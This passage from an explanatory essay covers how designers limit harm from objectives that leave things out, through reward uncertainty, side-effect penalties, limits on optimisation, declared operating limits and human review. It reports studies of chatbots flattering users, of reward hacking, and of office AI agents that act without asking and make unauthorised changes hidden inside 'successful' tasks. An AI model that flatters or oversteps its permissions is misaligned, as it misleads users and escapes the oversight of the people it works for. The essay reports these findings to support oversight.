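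The researchers then ran experiments with more than 2,400 participants. Some considered invented conflicts, and others talked to a chatbot about a real conflict of their own. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

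Since the participants were assigned at random, the flattery caused these differences. The experiments measured intentions after brief exchanges, so they do not show how many friendships ended or whether people changed their minds the next day. But they show that approval can be a poor guide to well-being. Training a model on these participants' ratings would make it more flattering, even though the flattery made them less willing to repair their relationships.

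### Do people return to what they value?

Economists often trust revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's choices, more than survey answers, because people can say they want something without acting on it. Someone may tell a researcher that she wants serious news and then spend the evening watching cooking videos, and it would be presumptuous to assume that her survey answer shows what she really wants. On this view, a company respects its users' judgement by following their behaviour instead of imposing someone else's judgement on them.

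Some of the evidence supports this. Participants in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, and Stray and colleagues' alternatives, which experts had chosen for their social benefits, made people's experience slightly worse. People who strongly want to leave a platform can also do so, an option most warehouse workers don't have.

The defence is weaker where habit is involved. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid some smartphone users to cut down on social media and let others set limits for themselves. From the responses, the researchers estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31 per cent of social media use. Clicks that result from such problems record things people would have preferred not to do.

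People may also stay on a platform because everyone else is there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for four weeks. The average was $59 if other students kept using it, but students would have paid an average of $28 to have everybody at their university, including themselves, give it up together. Much of the $59 seems to have been compensation for being the only one without TikTok, though a company could read it as the app's value to a student.

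The most direct test is to have people stop and see how they feel. Allcott and colleagues ran this test with about 35,000 users before the 2020 election (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, 2025). People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only one. For Instagram the improvement was 0.04. These effects are very small, and far from the damage some critics describe. But they are in the opposite direction from what the revealed-preference defence predicts, which is that people who give up something they value will feel worse.

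A company can answer that one click proves little, and that it cares whether people still use the product months later. Long-term use is a better test than clicks. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven platforms agreed that adding survey answers to a ranking can improve retention, so what people say they want sometimes matches what brings them back. The match is weaker for flattery, since the participants whom a chatbot had made surer of themselves and less ready to apologise were more willing to use it again.

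## Designing systems that allow for what the model omits

Designers cannot list everything that matters, but they can limit the damage caused by what they omit. They can make a system less certain of its objective, penalise it for disturbing its environment, restrict how hard it optimises or where it runs, and give people ways to correct it. Each method needs its own ontology and tends to fail when something that ontology leaves out matters.

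### Treating the objective as evidence

An engineer called Alice builds a robot that drives to a target. She expects only grass and dirt along the way, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and discourages driving on grass. The function doesn't penalise lava, so if the robot encounters lava on the shortest route, it drives into it.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that the robot should treat Alice's function as evidence of what she wanted in the places she had in mind. The robot considers many possible true rewards and estimates how likely Alice would have been to write her function under each:

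P(stated reward | true reward, training world) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true reward that a robot following the stated function would earn in the training world, and β describes how good Alice is at writing such functions. Bayes's rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. A reward that is higher for grass than for dirt becomes unlikely, because Alice's function keeps the robot off the grass. Rewards that differ only in how they score lava remain as likely as before, because the training world had no lava.

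In this example, every dirt square subtracts one point, and three equally likely rewards remain. The short route has four dirt squares and two lava squares, and the detour has ten dirt squares.

| Points for a lava square | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Alice's function) | −4 | −10 |
| −10 | −24 | −10 |
| +2 | 0 | −10 |
| Average of the three | −9.3 | −10 |
| Worst of the three | −24 | −10 |

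A robot that takes Alice literally chooses the short route, and so does one that goes by the average. Only a robot that guards against the worst case takes the detour, so the method requires the robot to be cautious as well as uncertain.

In simulations where lava covered 5 per cent of the test map, cautious robots of this kind entered it much less often than literal ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried a harder version in which the robot had no category for lava, only 50 sensor readings for each square. The cautious robot still did well if the reward used those readings directly. Both kinds of robot did worse if a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. Sorting made it harder for the cautious robot to find a reward that produced the same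 behaviour as Alice's function, and to work out how uncertain that reward was.

The robot also avoids pleasant surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected it would eventually have to ask the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method by letting the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, then treating those rewards together as evidence about one true reward. Adding environments reduces the number of surprises, but the robot remains just as uncertain about terrain that appears in none of them.

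### Penalties for side effects

A designer can also penalise a system for disturbing its surroundings, without listing everything it might break. The simplest penalty counts every difference from the starting state. This penalises moving a box as much as wedging it permanently in a corner, and it also penalises the system for changes it did not cause.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) instead penalises actions that make other states harder to reach than they would be if the system did nothing. Wedging the box incurs a large penalty because it rules out every arrangement with the box somewhere else. The exact calculation compares all pairs of states, which is practical only in tiny worlds. Ten blocks have 59 million possible arrangements, which make about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ pairs.

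Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, described the difficulty as a version of the frame problem, since an action can have many effects and nobody can write a penalty for each bad one. They used a method called attainable utility preservation, which gives the system some extra goals and penalises changes in its ability to pursue them:

score = reward − (λ/N) × Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

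Here N is the number of extra goals, Qᵢ is how well the system could pursue goal i afterwards, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For example, a robot might earn 10 points by cutting through a room and breaking a vase, which lowers Q for one extra goal from 8 to 3. Going round the room earns 9 points and lowers Q only to 7.9. If λ is 1, the scores are 5 and 8.9, so the robot goes round. If λ is 0.1, the scores are 9.5 and 8.99, so it breaks the vase.

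Turner and colleagues tested the method in a game that *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced. The player builds or removes patterns of cells on a grid and gets no reward for leaving the green patterns alone, so damage to them counts as a side effect. The table compares the method with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Damage to green patterns | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% as much | Higher |
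| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% as much | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% as much | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% as much | About the same |

One extra goal was enough, though the researchers tested the players only on their training levels. When λ was too high, the players stopped moving.

The extra goal came from a program that had learned to compress the player's view of the grid into a single number, so the penalty could respond only to what the player could see. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out a deeper limitation, which is that the options such penalties protect are the system's own. Scheduling software has the same options tomorrow whether or not a worker sleeps tonight. The paper proposes first limiting harm to the people affected, then letting the system pursue its objective only within that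 limit. Designers then have to specify what counts as harm, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Limits on optimisation

Simon's satisficer stops at the first option that is good enough. A quantiliser, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the best fraction q of a trusted set of options. If a share p of the trusted options is harmful, the chance of picking a harmful one is at most

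p / q

because at worst all the harmful options are in the top group. If one in 10,000 of the schedules that experienced managers write would injure somebody, a random pick from the top 10 per cent does so at most once in 1,000 times. A program that always takes the highest-scoring schedule might pick an injurious one every time. *Embedded Agency* compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten one in it, and asks where a trusted set comes from. If the managers never thought about sleep, most of their schedules may be bad for it.

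Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested a related method that keeps a system close to a base policy, meaning some existing way of behaving. The system maximises

proxy − λ√χ²

where χ² is zero if it encounters the same situations as the base policy equally often, and rises steeply as it spends time in situations the base policy rarely reaches. The theory calls for a larger λ when the proxy is less closely correlated with the true objective.

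One test used a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which the proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. Limiting how far each dose could differ from the base policy did not help. Slightly smaller doses looked similar one at a time, but together they took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty worked better because it also compared the glucose levels. Scores closer to zero are better in this table of true rewards:

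| Simulator | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

In the traffic and glucose simulators, the method improved on the base policy by about 85 per cent as much as training on the true objective did. In the pandemic simulator, whose proxy left out the political consequences of decisions, the figure was only 11 per cent. Staying close to the base policy prevented a disaster in all three simulators, but it could not make up for an aim missing from the proxy.

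These figures also somewhat overstate what a real designer could achieve, because Laidlaw and colleagues reported results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a real designer cannot observe the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) made this objection in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They trained systems against the worst true reward consistent with an assumed correlation, and got better worst-case results than Laidlaw's method. One version assumed that the true reward depended only on a known list of features, and it performed worse when the researchers tested it on features missing from the list.

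Weaker optimisation also reduces performance. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robots that choose among candidate movements. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely, and the better selection settings raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points. Very weak selection lost most of that gain, and no setting was best for every kind of error. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, the drawbacks of a general limit on optimisation would probably outweigh its benefits. The paper discusses an alternative in which training ignores outcomes beyond a short period, so that a system has less to gain from long schemes.

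### Declared limits of use

McCarthy's automatic landing system depended on airport staff to keep cows off the runway. Makers of automated vehicles cannot clear the roads, so they declare the conditions under which a vehicle is designed to drive itself. The standards body SAE International calls these conditions the operational design domain. They can include road type, area, speed, weather and time of day.

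The vehicle must be able to detect each boundary. It can compare its position with a map, for example, and use cameras and rain sensors to judge the weather. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, for heavy traffic on suitable motorways at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The system has a moisture sensor in a wheel housing to detect a wet road. When conditions are about to fall outside the domain, the system gives the driver about ten seconds to take over. If the driver does not respond, it brakes to a stop, switches on the hazard lights and makes an emergency call. A vehicle without a driver has to reach a safe state by itself, usually by stopping or pulling over.

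That response can also fail. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to get out of the traffic and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over after a crash is sensible if nobody is under the car, but the software did not detect that she was there.

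Another common response is for the system to ask a person for help, but this can fail when many vehicles need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars met dark traffic lights all over the city. Waymo later said that its cars could treat these as four-way stops, but that some had asked remote staff for confirmation, and the rush of requests caused delays that added to the congestion.

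An organisation could declare similar limits for a program that makes decisions about people. Robodebt's averaging was correct for people with steady wages, so its use could have been limited to people who earned the same every fortnight. But the program could not have identified those people from yearly tax totals. It would have needed their fortnightly earnings, which it lacked.

### Well-being as a measure and as a target

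An organisation can also measure well-being directly, by asking people how they are or waiting to see what happens to them. The effects it is looking for may be small. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent threshold, a trial needs about

16 / d²

people in each of two groups. For an effect of 0.06, the size that Allcott and colleagues found when people left Facebook, that is about 4,400 people per group. A large platform can survey that many. A care company with 300 staff cannot, and would do better to ask them what is wrong.

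Injuries and job losses may take years to appear. In "The Surrogate Index" (2019), Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues proposed a way to estimate such effects early. Researchers combine several early results into a forecast of the later one, using records of people whose later results they already know. In data from a Californian job-training programme, employment in the first year and a half gave a good estimate of the programme's effect on employment over nine years. The method assumes that a programme affects the later result only through the early ones, which is false for a work schedule that raises this year's earnings while slowly injuring people's backs.

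A measure of well-being can become a bad target like any other. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour "meaningful social interactions", and cited research on well-being. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, from internal documents, that the new formula gave one point for a like and 30 for a substantial comment. Facebook's researchers had warned that it rewarded outrage, since angry posts attract comments. The company had turned an idea about friendship into a count of comments, and publishers and political parties adapted their posts to the formula.

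Tying money to survey answers can also distort behaviour. Part of American hospitals' Medicare payments used to depend on patients' answers about how well staff had controlled their pain. Doctors worried that this encouraged them to prescribe opioids. Medicare removed the questions from the payment formula starting in 2018, although officials said they knew of no study showing this effect.

A company that uses a well-being survey only to approve or reject changes, and not as part of the objective, optimises for the survey less strongly but can still select for its errors. If the company tests 1,000 changes that have no effect, about 25 will appear to improve well-being at the usual significance threshold. If it keeps those 25, it is optimising for random errors in the survey. It can guard against this by repeating the trial with new people before adopting a change.

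### Participation, discretion and appeal

People affected by a system may know what its model leaves out. "Targeting the Poor" (2012), by Vivi Alatas, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues, reports an experiment in 640 Indonesian villages, where the government wanted to give money to the poorest households. In some villages, a formula estimated each household's spending from its possessions. In others, residents met and ranked everyone from richest to poorest.

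The formula was somewhat better at finding people who lived on less than two dollars a day, but residents were more satisfied with the rankings. The researchers found no sign that local elites had captured the process. Residents seemed to have a different idea of poverty, so part of the apparent error was disagreement about who counted as poor.

People can be satisfied with a process they took part in even if their participation didn't change the result. Benjamin Olken's 2010 study of 49 Indonesian villages compared choosing public projects at ordinary meetings with choosing them by direct vote. Voting made villagers much more satisfied but had far less effect on which projects they got. An organisation that consults people should therefore record which decisions changed as a result.

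Human reviewers assigned to catch a system's errors in individual cases often defer to it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The doctors in Obermeyer's hospital study likewise corrected only a little of the program's bias.

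Reviewers do better in some settings. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child neglect see a computer's risk score before deciding whether to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when overriding them required a supervisor's approval. This is probably because the staff had also heard the call and could look up the family's records, while the radiologists had only the image.

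Discretion can also make decisions worse. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied American bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When overruling it, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10 per cent did better. But the researchers scored judges by defendants' misconduct before trial, which leaves out what jail does to the people a judge detains.

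Appeals can correct errors that reviewers miss, if people use them. The health research organisation KFF found that private insurers in the American Medicare system denied 3.4 million requests for approval of treatment in 2022. Patients or their doctors appealed about 10 per cent of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 83 per cent of the denials appealed, or about 8 per cent of all denials. People may have appealed mainly the strongest cases, so the other denials may have been wrong less often. But illness makes it harder to appeal, so a low number of appeals is poor evidence that decisions are sound. A successful appeal helps only one person unless somebody uses it to correct the rule, as the Robodebt tribunal cases showed.

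### Checking an office assistant

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) offers evidence for a manager who wants an AI agent to handle her office's email, calendars and support tickets. It tested 11 models from several companies on 201 tasks of this kind, many of which contained traps.

A designer should begin with what the agent represents. In one test, the agent had records of messages, events and tickets, and tools for changing them. An ordinary test checks only whether the requested result exists at the end. This test also listed the changes the user had authorised and counted any others as collateral damage. For example, if the user asked the agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, cancelling the whole series would count as damage. Neither the agent's records nor the list included what people know but have not written down, such as that two colleagues have fallen out. The test therefore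 measured whether the agent exceeded its permission, not how much harm it did.

An agent can finish a task sooner by guessing what the user means than by asking. In one test, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two emails have that subject. Although the models were instructed to ask, they made a change without asking in 38.8 per cent of the ambiguous tasks. Training may not fix this easily. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained versions learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant.

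The manager might not notice any harm, because the task would look finished. The models took unauthorised actions in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs counted as successful. The second figure includes ambiguous tasks, which counted as successes automatically because they had no required result. Without those tasks it was 4.1 per cent, a better estimate of how often completed work involves hidden damage. These rates come from difficult test cases and models that are no longer the newest, so they are not a reliable forecast of errors in her own office.

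About half of the runs with damage affected somebody outside the organisation, so the first sign might be a customer's complaint. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for the same problem in agents that write code, and warns that apparent success may reassure users. The manager should therefore log every change the agent makes, compare a sample with the original requests, and ask recipients about the agent's messages.

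The manager also needs to decide who can stop the agent. In a smaller trial with three models, a policy of confirming actions first reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 per cent but lowered task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points. Having the agent preview its changes lowered completion by less, but clearly reduced the damage for only one model. A reasonable compromise is to require confirmation for messages that leave the office, which nobody can take back, and let the agent make internal changes that staff can undo. If users have to approve 50 messages a day, they may stop reading them, so the manager should occasionally insert a wrong one to see whether anybody catches it. Customers cannot see the log or press the confirmation button, so they need the name of a person who will answer them and has the authority to switch the agent off.
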